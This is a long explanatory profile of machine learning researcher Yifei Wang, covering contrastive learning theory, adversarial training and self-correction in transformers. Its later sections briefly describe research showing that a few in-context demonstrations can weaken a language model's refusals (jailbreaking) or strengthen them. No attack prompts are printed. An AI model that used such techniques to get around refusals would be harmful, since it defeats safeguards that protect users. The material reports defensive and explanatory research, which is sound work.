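# Yifei Wang: career and research from Peking University to MIT and Amazon

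## Education, positions, collaborators and awards

Yifei Wang is a machine learning researcher whose work ranges from the mathematics of how models learn without labels to the safety and inner workings of language models. Yifei Wang finished a doctorate in applied mathematics at Peking University in 2023, became a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that December, and has since moved to Amazon. The latest evidence of a position is from March 2026, when *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) listed Yifei Wang at the Amazon AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, with an amazon.com address.

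The computer science bibliography dblp keeps numbered records for six researchers named Yifei Wang. The one from Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences is listed as *Yifei Wang 0001*. The others are at Brandeis, Auckland, Berkeley, Stanford and Central South University in Changsha.

### Peking University, 2013–2023

According to Yifei Wang's profile on the website of ZERO Lab, a Peking University research group, Wang studied for a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics from 2013 to 2017, did master's study in machine perception from 2017 to 2019, and began a PhD in applied mathematics in 2019, all at Peking University. Wang's homepage in April 2024 dated the PhD 2023 and did not mention a master's degree, so the master's study probably led straight into the PhD.

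Yifei Wang did two industry internships in these years. The first, from September 2018 to February 2019, was on ad selection at Phoenix Nest, Baidu's advertising platform. The second, from September 2019 to July 2020, was on disentangled representations at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in Beijing. The earliest item in Wang's dblp record, a July 2020 preprint on robustness and disentanglement, matches the second internship in topic and date.

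Yisen Wang, Jiansheng Yang and Zhouchen Lin supervised Yifei Wang's doctorate. The homepage lists the three together, while the lab profile specifies that Yifei Wang worked in ZERO Lab, which Lin led, with Yang and Yisen Wang as co-supervisors. Yang was in the School of Mathematical Sciences, Yifei Wang's own school, while Lin and Yisen Wang were in electrical engineering and computer science. According to Peking University's profile, Yisen Wang is an assistant professor who works on self-supervised learning theory, trustworthy machine learning and graph learning, topics that also broadly describe Yifei Wang's doctoral papers. Yisen Wang was the most frequent co-author of the three, with 30 of the 31 works in the dblp record for 2020 to 2023, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Lin co-wrote 12 and Yang 11.

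Much of Wang's doctoral research concerned self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself. Xiaojun Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SSL4RL*, describe a simple example in which a program rotates an image and the model predicts the angle. Nobody has to label the image, because the angle is already known. Researchers use such tasks to get a good embedding, or representation, which is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. They can then use the embedding for search or classification.

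Contrastive learning is a kind of self-supervised learning that begins by randomly altering each input, a step called augmentation. An image, for example, may be cropped, flipped, blurred or recoloured. Training pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. Yifei Wang's 2022 paper on "augmentation overlap" offers an explanation of why this sorts images by what they show.

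Adversarial robustness was the other large theme. An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. In adversarial training, developers train a model on such examples so that it resists them.

By October 2023, this interest had extended to language models, with the preprint *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, which Yifei Wang wrote with Zeming Wei and Yisen Wang. Alignment means making a model act as its developers and users intend, including refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to answer a request it should refuse. The demonstrations are examples in the prompt. A language model can pick up a task from such examples with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), an ability called in-context learning.

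### MIT and the move to Amazon

In December 2023 Yifei Wang joined MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) to work with Stefanie Jegelka, a machine learning researcher with posts at MIT and the Technical University of Munich. A few months later, Wang's homepage listed broader research aims than the lab profile did. These were to understand self-supervised methods and design better ones, to learn when alignment fails, and to explain how architectures such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, work. Wang also served as an area chair, overseeing part of the peer review, for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

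The affiliations on Yifei Wang's papers suggest a move from MIT to Amazon around autumn 2025. *LANPO* (Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2025), dated 21 October 2025, still listed MIT, while *Monet* (Qixun Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from November 2025, and *CSRv2* (Lixuan Guo, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2026), from February 2026, listed the Amazon AGI SF Lab. These dates are only a rough guide, because authors revise papers after posting them and may or may not update their affiliations. *Route Experts by Sequence, Not by Token* (Wen, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2025) still listed MIT in a version dated 30 March 2026. It is safer to say that Yifei Wang had joined Amazon by February 2026.

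Amazon set up the lab for long-term research, starting with AI agents, which are systems that can act in the digital and physical worlds. David Luan headed the lab when it opened. It is unclear how Yifei Wang's work fits into that programme. *Monet*, *CSRv2* and the March 2026 paper are evidence that Wang works at Amazon, but not of what the job involves, because the work was done at MIT before the move, according to a footnote in each.

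These and other papers from the last months at MIT suggest where the research was heading. Several concern reasoning and use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Li and colleagues objected that such training usually reduces a language model's attempt at a problem to a single number and discards the written reasoning. Their method stores summaries of past attempts and uses them to guide new ones. When the researchers gave the model the correct answer to the problem it was working on, accuracy rose sharply in training but did not improve in testing. They therefore tried two safer kinds of guidance. One was self-correction, in which the model judged its earlier attempt, without being told whether it was right, and then improved its answer. The other was a set of general lessons from similar problems.

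A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 62.3% on four sets of mathematics problems after ordinary training with numerical rewards. Adding either self-correction or lessons from similar problems to the training raised the average modestly, to 64.0% and 64.9% respectively. In both cases, the model answered the test questions without extra guidance. Training with both additions gave 62.9%, less than either alone.

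*SSL4RL*, by Xiaojun Guo and colleagues, applies self-supervised learning, the subject of Wang's doctorate, to models that handle both images and text. It uses self-supervised tasks as a source of rewards. Training on the rotation task raised a small model's average on MMBench, a test of questions about images, from 73.0% to 80.4%. A contrastive task, deciding whether two altered views came from the same image, lowered it to 69.3%. The researchers suspected that the alterations were too mild, and performance recovered when they made them stronger. A task that works well for learning embeddings from scratch may therefore be a poor choice for improving a model that can already interpret images and generate text.

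Qixun Wang and colleagues trained a model to do part of its visual reasoning in embeddings instead of words. At certain points the model stops generating text and repeatedly uses its own internal representation as the next input, then returns to text. These embeddings replace the cropped or marked-up images that other systems get from external tools.

Many large language models contain "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token (a word or piece of a word). Usually every token gets the same number of experts. Wen and colleagues found that about 60% of tokens were nearly as predictable when they cut the number from eight to four or six, while about a tenth became much harder to predict. To use computation more efficiently, they let all the tokens in a text compete for a shared budget of experts. The average score over five tasks rose from 14.5 to 22.0 with a budget of two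 experts per token, and from 29.7 to 31.5 with eight, so the change helps most when computation is scarce.

### Collaborators

After moving to MIT, Yifei Wang gained new co-authors and kept publishing with earlier ones. The dblp record, last updated on 17 February 2026, lists 62 distinct works. Of these, 31 are from 2024 and 2025, and Yisen Wang is on 25 of those. Jegelka is on 14 works, all from 2024 onwards, and Yisen Wang is also on ten of them. Joint work with the other two advisers nearly stopped after 2023, with Lin on one work and Yang on none.

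Among the younger researchers around Yisen Wang, Qi Zhang has written with Yifei Wang most often, co-authoring 12 works between 2022 and 2025, many on the theory of self-supervised learning. Tianqi Du has co-authored seven works with him. At MIT, Yifei Wang also wrote with Sharut Gupta and Tommi Jaakkola on self-supervised learning, and with Xinyi Wu and Ali Jadbabaie on how transformers process sequences.

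Another group formed around Bo Chen at Xidian University and Chenyu You at Stony Brook University, with Tiansheng Wen and Lixuan Guo, who have ties to both universities. Their joint papers with Yifei Wang deal largely with reducing the computation needed to run models, often using sparse embeddings, in which all but a few numbers are zero. The dblp record omits the 2025 paper that introduced their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation, as well as a 2020 paper from the computational linguistics conference COLING that is listed on the homepage, so the counts above are minimums.

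### Awards

The awards on the homepage in April 2024 were these:

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best machine learning paper, out of 685 | ECML-PKDD, a European machine learning conference | *Reparameterized Sampling for Generative Adversarial Networks* |
| 2021 | Silver best paper | Workshop on adversarial machine learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* |
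| 2021, 2022 | National Scholarship | China | |
| 2022 | Baidu Scholarship runner-up, top 20 in the country | Baidu | |
| 2022 | Principal Scholarship | Peking University | |
| 2023 | Excellent Graduate | Beijing, and separately Peking University | |
| 2024 | Wenjun Wu Outstanding PhD Dissertation runner-up, top 14 in the country | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) | Doctoral dissertation |

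Yifei Wang announced the dissertation award in February 2024. The ICML workshop paper, on why adversarial training can also teach a model to generate images, was published in its final form at ICLR 2022. The lab profile lists a 2021 workshop paper with a different title, *Demystifying Adversarial Training via A Unified Probabilistic Framework*, which appears to be the earlier version. This list predates a runner-up award at an ICLR 2025 workshop.

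Peking University's site also lists the ECML-PKDD prize among Yisen Wang's honours. The winning paper, *Reparameterized Sampling for Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang and colleagues (2021), presents a way to get better images from an already trained generator. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. An earlier method, MH-GAN, proposed unrelated images one after another and used the discriminator's scores to accept or reject each, but it rejected most of them. Yifei Wang and colleagues instead made each proposal by slightly changing the random numbers behind the current image, so that it refined the last, and proved that they could still calculate the correct acceptance probability.

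That proof is central to the paper. Normally, a sampler that proposes images close to the current one would need to know how probable each image is among real images, which nobody knows. Here the unknown quantities cancel, so the sampler needs only the random numbers, the rule for changing them and the discriminator's scores, all of which it has. In theory, with an ideal discriminator and under standard mathematical conditions, a long enough run produces images with the same distribution as the real ones.

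The new method was clearly more efficient than MH-GAN but did not consistently improve image quality. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, it accepted between 20% and 50% of its proposals, while MH-GAN mostly accepted under 5%. With one common generator, its Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, was 3.54, compared with 3.23 for MH-GAN and 3.22 for the generator alone. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the same type of generator scored higher with MH-GAN (3.11) than with the new method (2.69).

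## The theory of contrastive learning

The main theoretical paper of Yifei Wang's doctoral years addresses why contrastive learning groups images by class even though it trains without labels. In the resulting embeddings, cars sit near other cars and horses near other horses, and a simple classifier can separate them. Training should, if anything, work against this grouping, because in a data set with ten equally common classes, such as CIFAR-10, about one in ten of the images it pushes away from a given car is also a car.

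*Chaos is a Ladder* (Yifei Wang, Qi Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed that data augmentation leads contrastive learning to group samples of the same class. A journal article, *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang, 2025), extended the argument. Yifei Wang and Qi Zhang contributed equally to both papers.

### The InfoNCE loss

Both papers analyse InfoNCE, a widely used loss (the number that training tries to reduce):

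$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\left(f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)\right)}\right]$$

Here *f* is the encoder, the network that turns an image into an embedding. The inputs *x* and *x*⁺ are two altered copies of one image, known as a positive pair. The *M* inputs *x*ᵢ⁻ are negatives, altered copies of images picked at random. Every embedding has length 1, so multiplying two of them gives a similarity score between −1 (opposite) and 1 (identical). The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over these random choices.

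The loss falls when the two copies of an image move closer together, because the top of the fraction grows. It also falls when a copy moves away from the negatives, because the bottom shrinks. In 2020 Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola explained contrastive learning through these two effects: matching the copies of each image and spreading the embeddings evenly over a sphere.

Yifei Wang and colleagues proved that minimizing the contrastive loss does not guarantee embeddings that are useful for classification. The loss is at its minimum when all augmented copies of an image share one embedding and the embeddings of different images are spread evenly. If they are spread without regard to class, a classifier using them does barely better than guessing, which for ten classes means about 10% accuracy. This can happen when the augmentations are so weak that no two images ever produce the same copy.

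### The conditional independence assumption

An earlier theory, from a 2019 paper by Sanjeev Arora, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues, did guarantee good classification, but it assumed conditional independence. This means that once the class *y* is known, one copy of an image gives no further information about the other:

$$p(x,x^+\mid y)=p(x\mid y)\,p(x^+\mid y)$$

Under this assumption, two crops of one car photo would be no more alike than crops of two different car photos. This almost resolves the puzzle, because each crop's partner is in effect a crop of a random car photo. Pulling the two together therefore pulls the crop, on average, towards the centre of the car class, much as training with labels does.

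Real augmentations break the assumption, because two crops of a red car in snow will usually share the paint, the snow or the light. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and estimated that two copies were 3.83 times as likely to occur together as independence would predict. This is only rough evidence, because they estimated the probabilities from similarities between the embeddings of a contrastively trained model, and such training itself makes copies of one image similar.

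The 2019 guarantee also grew weaker as the number of negatives increased, whereas in practice more negatives usually help.

### How overlapping copies link a class

Contrastive learning uses much stronger augmentations than ordinary training with labels. For example, tight crops from photos of two different cars may both show only a wheel, making it hard to tell which car each crop came from. Yifei Wang and colleagues call this augmentation overlap.

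In their explanation, training gives all copies of the first car, including the crop of its wheel, nearly the same embedding. It does the same for the second car. If the two wheel crops are identical, the encoder must give them the same embedding, because it receives the same input. The two cars therefore end up with nearly the same embedding, although training never treated them as a pair.

The same reasoning extends to a whole class. Imagine a graph with one point for each image, where a line joins two images if some altered copy of one is identical to some altered copy of the other. If these lines connect all the images of a class, directly or through other images, then matching the copies of each image brings the whole class together. In the paper's title, "chaos" refers to the overlap between altered copies, and "ladder" to the chain of linked images through which training brings the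 class together.

Consider four images: three cars, A, B and C, and a black pen.

- With fairly strong cropping, A and B can both yield the same wheel, and B and C the same headlight. A and C have no copy in common, but both end up with B's embedding, so the three cars form one group. The pen shares no copy with any car, and training pushes it away.
- With weak cropping, every crop keeps nearly the whole photo and no two images share a copy. Training can still match the copies of each image perfectly, but nothing draws A towards B. A is as likely to land beside the pen as beside another car.
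- With excessive cropping, only tiny patches remain, and both C and the pen can yield a patch of plain black. That one link joins the pen to C and, through C, to the other two cars. All four images collapse into one group.

Yifei Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they varied only the size of the crops:

| Share of the image each crop keeps | Links that join images of the same class | Classification accuracy |
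|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | All, but there are few links | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% | 75% |
| 1–3% | 12.4% | 29% |

They made 20 altered copies of each image and linked two images if their closest copies were nearly the same in a model's embedding space. This test is looser than the definition, which requires the copies to be identical.

The researchers also worked out how strong augmentation must be to connect images in a simplified setting, where images are random points on a sphere. Having more images reduces the strength required, since each image has closer neighbours, while images that take more numbers to describe require stronger augmentation. For real images, random noise strong enough to create overlap would also hide what they show. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason practitioners crop and recolour images instead.

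### Assumptions and bounds

The 2022 theory assumes that augmentation never changes an image's class and that the images of each class form a connected graph. It also assumes perfect matching, meaning that an encoder with the lowest possible contrastive loss gives all augmented copies of an image the same embedding.

To measure how useful the embeddings are, the theory uses a simple classifier that compares each one with the average embedding of each of the *K* classes. Its loss, written below with a superscript *μ*, is low when the classifier confidently picks the right class. If augmentation preserves the class, then for any encoder

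$$\mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{\text{CE}}(f)+\log\frac{M}{K}\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f)+\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid y)}+\mathcal{O}(M^{-1/2})$$

The constant log(*M*/*K*) is needed because one loss sums over *M* negatives and the other over *K* classes. The variance measures how spread out the embeddings of a class are. The last term halves when the number of negatives roughly quadruples. There is a similar lower bound.

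The variance is the weak point, because nothing so far keeps it small. This is where the chain comes in. If each class is connected and the matching is perfect, all the images in a class share one embedding and the variance is zero. For the encoder *f*\* that minimises the contrastive loss, this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f^\star)-\mathcal{O}(M^{-1/2})\;\le\;\mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{\text{CE}}(f^\star)+\log\frac{M}{K}\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f^\star)+\mathcal{O}(M^{-1/2})$$

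With many negatives, the loss computed without labels therefore nearly determines the classification loss. The proof also makes it less worrying that training pushes cars away from other cars. It treats the negatives as a random sample of all the classes, which helps to estimate where the class centres lie, and negatives from the image's own class belong in that sample.

The 2025 version allows for errors. With the constant absorbed into the losses (marked by bars), its upper bound is

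$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mCE}}(f)\;\le\;\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{contr}}(f)+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here *ε* is the largest distance between the embeddings of two copies of one image, and *D* is the number of links needed to connect the two most distant images in a class. Small mismatches add up along a chain, so long chains loosen the bound. *α* is the probability that two copies of an image belong to different classes, and *e* is the constant 2.718. An appendix to the 2022 paper had already allowed for imperfect matching, but not for copies that differ in class.

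These error terms can be large. If one pair in a hundred has mismatched classes, the *α* term alone is 0.4, while the adjusted classification loss lies between −2 and 2. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what makes augmentations good than for predicting a model's accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a better upper bound under the old assumption of conditional independence. Its extra error shrinks to zero as the number of negatives grows, while in earlier bounds it levelled off or grew without limit. Another result replaces *D* with a formula based on the graph's eigenvalues, which reflect how tightly the graph is connected.

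### Choosing a model without labels

The theory led to a way of comparing trained models without labelled images. It begins by making several altered copies of each image and finding each copy's nearest neighbour in the embedding space. The copy counts as confused if that neighbour came from a different image. The share of confused copies is the average confusion ratio (ACR), and the final measure, average relative confusion (ARC), compares its values before and after training:

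$$\text{ARC}=\frac{1-\text{ACR}(f_{\text{final}})}{1-\text{ACR}(f_{\text{init}})}$$

If 80% of copies are confused before training and 20% after, the share that isn't confused rises from 20% to 80%, so ARC is 0.8/0.2, or 4. With very weak augmentations, perhaps only 5% are confused at the start and none at the end, so ARC is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A high score means that the copies overlapped a good deal at first and the model still learned to match them.

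Yifei Wang and colleagues tested ARC on three sets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. They used SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and BYOL, a related method without negatives. As they strengthened the cropping, ARC and accuracy rose and fell together. In a harder test on CIFAR-10, with random combinations of cropping and recolouring, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of ARC was 0.80.

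The 2025 paper reports that ARC also tracked accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The paper introduces a version of ARC that is less sensitive to odd crops, such as a piece of a car that resembles a horse. Across 33 augmentation settings on CIFAR-10, this version had a correlation of 0.954 with accuracy, compared with 0.905 for an existing label-free test that trains a small classifier to predict how far an image has been rotated. The contrastive loss was a poor guide, mostly staying between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

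The new measure takes less computation than the rotation test because it requires no extra training, but 33 settings are too few to draw a strong conclusion from the difference between the two correlations. The CIFAR-10 experiments support using the measure to choose augmentations, but they all used the same architecture, ResNet-18, so they don't show whether the measure is also useful for choosing between architectures.

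### What the theory leaves out

Architecture is the most important omission. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues that a theory must account for the kind of network and the training algorithm. If augmented copies of different images never overlap, any guarantee that ignores the kind of network becomes vacuous. On an artificial data set without overlap, some encoders with the lowest possible contrastive loss allowed perfect classification, while others were no better than guessing. Linear encoders did well on this data set, which shows that overlap is not always necessary, and the paper proves a guarantee that explains their success.

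This is compatible with Yifei Wang's counterexample, in which a minimal loss gave useless embeddings, but it suggests another way to avoid that result. It probably matters for real photographs too, since crops from two photos will rarely be identical in every pixel. A near match can link two cars only if the network gives similar crops similar embeddings, which depends on its design and training. Some of the sorting attributed to augmentation in the theory may therefore come from the network.

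A remark in the appendix to *Chaos is a Ladder* comes closest to a reply. It suggests that approximate overlap may be enough in practice because deep networks are continuous and can extrapolate. This concedes that the network plays a part, but the paper does not analyse how. The 2025 version does not cite the critique.

The assumption that augmentation preserves the class is also doubtful. Yifei Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* that real augmentations often violate it. The theory's ideal outcome, one embedding for each class, would suit only tasks that use those same classes. If all cars were one class, for example, the embeddings could not be used to tell one model of car from another.

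### Masked images and rotations

Yifei Wang and co-authors also applied ideas from contrastive learning to adversarial training and, later, to embeddings without negative numbers. Two other papers extended the approach to different kinds of self-supervised learning.

In *How Mask Matters* (2022), Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang studied masked autoencoders, which hide much of an image, typically 75%, and learn to reconstruct the hidden part from the rest. They showed that this training indirectly matches pairs of copies. When two different visible parts go with the same hidden part, the model must produce the same output from both, so they act as a positive pair. Their main theorem is that the reconstruction loss is at least half the loss for matching these pairs, up to a constant and a small error, so a model that reconstructs well also matches the pairs well. The proof assumes that the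 network can reproduce an image accurately when nothing is hidden.

At MIT, Yifei Wang, Hu and colleagues turned to equivariant methods, which train embeddings to retain information about how an image was altered. In one such task, a model predicts how far an image has been rotated. The angle is chosen at random, regardless of the image's class, so it is unclear why predicting it should teach a model about classes. They argue that angle and class become related once the rotated image is given. Someone who recognises a car, for example, can work out the angle because they know the wheels belong at the bottom. A model that learns to recognise classes will therefore predict angles better.

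They also found that architecture made a large difference. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's augmentations, an ordinary network trained on the rotation task reached 59.06% classification accuracy. A network of similar size, designed to respond consistently to 90-degree rotations, reached 82.26%, closer to the 89.49% they report for SimCLR itself.

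## From adversarial robustness to the safety of language models

Yifei Wang came to the safety of language models through adversarial examples, which Wang studied alongside contrastive learning during the doctorate. By April 2024, Wang's homepage listed papers on adversarial training for vision transformers, on making such training protect all classes more equally, and on why models often lose robustness late in training. Under the same heading, "Adversarial Learning", Wang wrote that powerful language models need guardrails against abuse. Wang aimed to learn when alignment fails and to build models that withstand both attacks and unfamiliar data. There appears to be no public talk, post or interview in which Wang says more about safety, so the papers are the best guide to how this interest developed.

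### Why robust classifiers can generate images

Adversarial training can, as a side effect, make a classifier useful for generating images. If a program starts with an image of random noise and keeps adjusting it to make the classifier more confident that the image shows a horse, the result can look like a horse. The same process with an ordinary classifier does not produce a realistic picture. Researchers had shown this by 2019, and Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang and colleagues offered an explanation in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (2022).

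Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\hat x-x\|\le\varepsilon}-\log p_\theta(y\mid\hat x)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the altered image *x̂*, within a small distance *ε* of the real image *x*, that most damages the prediction of the correct label *y*. The outer problem is to adjust the weights *θ* so that the classifier labels the altered image correctly.

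The explanation compares this with training an energy-based model, which gives every possible pair (*u*, *v*) a score *f* and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(u,v)=\frac{\exp\left(f_\theta(u,v)\right)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With labelled data, the pair is an image and a label, and the score is the classifier's usual output for that label. Training raises the scores of real pairs and lowers the scores of pairs that the model generates. If an unrealistic image has a high score, the model is likely to generate it, and training then lowers its score.

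Yifei Wang and colleagues showed that adversarial training does something similar. The usual attack changes an image in small steps. Part of each step makes the image more probable overall under the model, as a sampler would, and the rest pushes it away from its correct label. Adversarial examples are therefore a biased sample of the images the model would generate. The weight update that follows also matches one part of the update for an energy-based model. The other part keeps the scores of an image and its altered copy similar. The original form of adversarial training lacks this part, but a later variant, TRADES, adds a penalty that serves the same purpose.

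Ordinary training uses real images where an energy-based model would use images it generated itself. This takes little compute and gives good accuracy, but the classifier never learns to rate unrealistic images as improbable, so it is little help in generating images from noise.

The same framework covers unlabelled data if the pair consists of two images and the score is the similarity of their embeddings. Replacing the generated images with real ones then leads to the InfoNCE loss of contrastive learning. Other researchers had already trained contrastive models on adversarial examples, and the framework provided a theoretical reason for this.

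It also pointed to a flaw in the earlier method of generating images, which made the chosen class more likely but lowered the image's overall probability. Reversing that effect raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 9.26 to 9.80 with the same classifier. A model trained without labels scored 9.61 with a new sampler, compared with 5.37 with a sampler based on the standard attack.

The unlabelled model did much worse on a second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. It scored 40.25, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, a diffusion model with a similar Inception Score. The generated images had realistic overall shapes but visible faults in the details. This fits the theory's limits, since adversarial examples stay close to real images and training on them teaches the model little about images far from the data, where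 generation begins.

### Whether adversarial examples contain real features

A year later, Yifei Wang and co-authors studied why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had given a well-known answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but are brittle and meaningless to people. On this view, an attack on a picture of a dog adds faint patterns that really are associated with cats, and the classifier responds to them correctly. As evidence, they trained a classifier on images containing only such features, and it did well on ordinary photographs.

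In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues objected that a feature's success in one kind of training is a weak test of whether it is real. If every training picture of a cat carries the same meaningless mark, a classifier can learn to rely on that mark, which has nothing to do with cats. A feature that captures something real should also help under other kinds of training.

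They therefore built two versions of each data set, following the 2019 method. A program altered images until a trained classifier represented them the same way as the originals. Using an adversarially trained classifier produced images with robust features, while using an ordinary one produced images with non-robust features. They then trained models on each version in four ways: with labels, with contrastive learning, by reconstructing masked images, and by diffusion, in which a model learns to remove noise. They fitted a simple classifier to the resulting embeddings and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method achieved with natural images.

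On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the 2019 work, which used only training with labels, the two had scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823. The gap between the lowest scores was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, at 0.672 and 0.134. Ang Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training.

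Adversarial examples made for one network trained with labels usually fooled label-trained networks with other designs. They rarely fooled a network trained in another way, even if it had the same design as the first.

The 2019 paper also reported that ordinary training on robust features could make a classifier robust. Ang Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, and found little protection. In one test, a classifier trained with labels on the robust images classified only 3.52% of attacked images correctly, and the contrastive model 0.23%. Ordinary training on robust features is therefore not enough, and they suggested adversarial training that combines several learning methods.

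How far this refutes the earlier paper depends on what counts as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues were explaining the errors of classifiers trained with labels, and for those classifiers the brittle patterns predict the label. The new results don't contradict that, but they undermine the stronger idea that the patterns are a general property of the images that any good learner would pick up. The non-robust images came from a classifier trained with labels, which might have favoured that kind of training, but patterns extracted from the other three kinds of model did not transfer well either.

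### Self-correction as learning from scored answers

A jailbreak for a language model is much like an adversarial example for an image classifier, since both are inputs designed to defeat the model's training. In October 2023, Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang reported that a few examples in a prompt can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals. Yifei Wang's own homepage describes Anthropic's 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking as an extension of this work.

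People usually choose such examples. Yifei Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, asked whether a model could instead learn from its own attempts. In self-correction, the prompt for each new attempt contains triplets of a question *x*, an earlier answer *y* and a score *r* for that answer. Ordinary in-context learning uses pairs of questions and good answers, but here some answers may be bad, and the model has to use the scores to tell which.

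Developers align models by training them on the same kind of data, answers that people or other models have ranked. The researchers therefore call self-correction "in-context alignment". Unlike alignment training, self-correction doesn't change the model's weights.

Real language is too complicated for a proof, so the theory uses a much simpler task. The question is a list of numbers, and the right answer is that list multiplied by a hidden matrix. The model sees several wrong answers with scores, never the right one, and has to produce something closer to it. If *W* is the current guess at the matrix, the prediction is *Wx*, and the theory measures how well it fits the ranking with the Plackett–Luce model:

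$$P(\tau)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{-d_i}}{e^{-d_i}+\dots+e^{-d_N}}$$

Here *τ* lists the *N* answers from best to worst, and *d*ᵢ is the squared distance from the prediction to the *i*-th answer in that list. The first factor is the probability of picking the best answer out of all of them, the second is the probability of picking the next best out of the rest, and so on. Answers closer to the prediction are more likely to be picked. The ranking loss is −log *P*, so reducing it moves the prediction towards highly scored answers. With two answers, the formula for *P* becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard choice in alignment training. The first factor alone has the form of InfoNCE, which connects this paper to the earlier work on contrastive learning.

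For two answers, with *y*₁ the better, one step of gradient descent (the usual way of reducing a loss) changes the prediction by

$$\Delta W x=2\eta\left(y_1-\beta_1y_1-\beta_2y_2\right)=2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1-y_2)$$

where *η* is the step size and the weights *β* add up to 1, with more weight on the answer nearer to the prediction. The prediction moves in the direction that leads from the worse answer to the better one, and it moves further when it starts out near the worse one. For example, let the prediction be 4, the better answer 6 and the worse answer 3. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction rises to about 4.57. If the scores were the wrong way round, it would instead fall slightly, to about 3.97.

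### What the proof requires of a transformer

A transformer cannot change its weights while it responds. Instead of changing *W* to shift the predictions, it can shift all the answers by the opposite amount as it processes the prompt, which has the same effect on the loss. Yifei Wang and colleagues proved that there are weights that make a transformer do this.

The construction relies on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel. In the two-answer case, one head finds the answer with the highest score, and another computes the average weighted by *β*. Both use softmax, a function that can put nearly all the weight on the largest value. Linear attention, a simpler form common in theories of in-context learning, is poorly suited to picking out the best answer.

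Softmax can easily find the highest score but not the second or third highest. For more than two answers, the proof therefore uses a stack of transformer blocks, each with three heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each item separately. In each block, the heads find the best remaining answer and apply its part of the update. The feed-forward network then masks that answer so that the next block can find the next best. Ranking *N* answers takes *N* − 1 blocks.

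This proves that these components are enough, but not that a transformer needs them or that training would find these weights. The researchers trained small transformers on the artificial task to look for evidence on both points. A 20-layer model made better predictions as it saw more scored answers. Ordinary gradient descent did better than the transformer with few examples, but the transformer was slightly better once there were about 14 examples. The transformer's errors were much larger when some of the scores were replaced with random numbers.

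Removing components also hurt performance. Models with linear attention or no feed-forward network could hardly do the task. A model with one head did poorly, while three, four and six heads gave similar results, in line with the three heads in the proof. However, each head had a fixed size, so the one-head model was also smaller, which may partly explain its poor result. Adding layers helped up to about 15 and then made little difference. The construction would need 19 blocks for the 20 answers, so the trained model may have found a different method.

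### Tests on social bias and jailbreaks

The researchers tested the idea on real language models with a procedure called Checking-as-Context, in which the model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. They used Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat, two open models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each.

The first test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using it. The right answer is "unknown", unless the text includes a detail that shows who it was. A second attempt improved the results for nearly every kind of bias, though Llama 2 did slightly worse on physical appearance.

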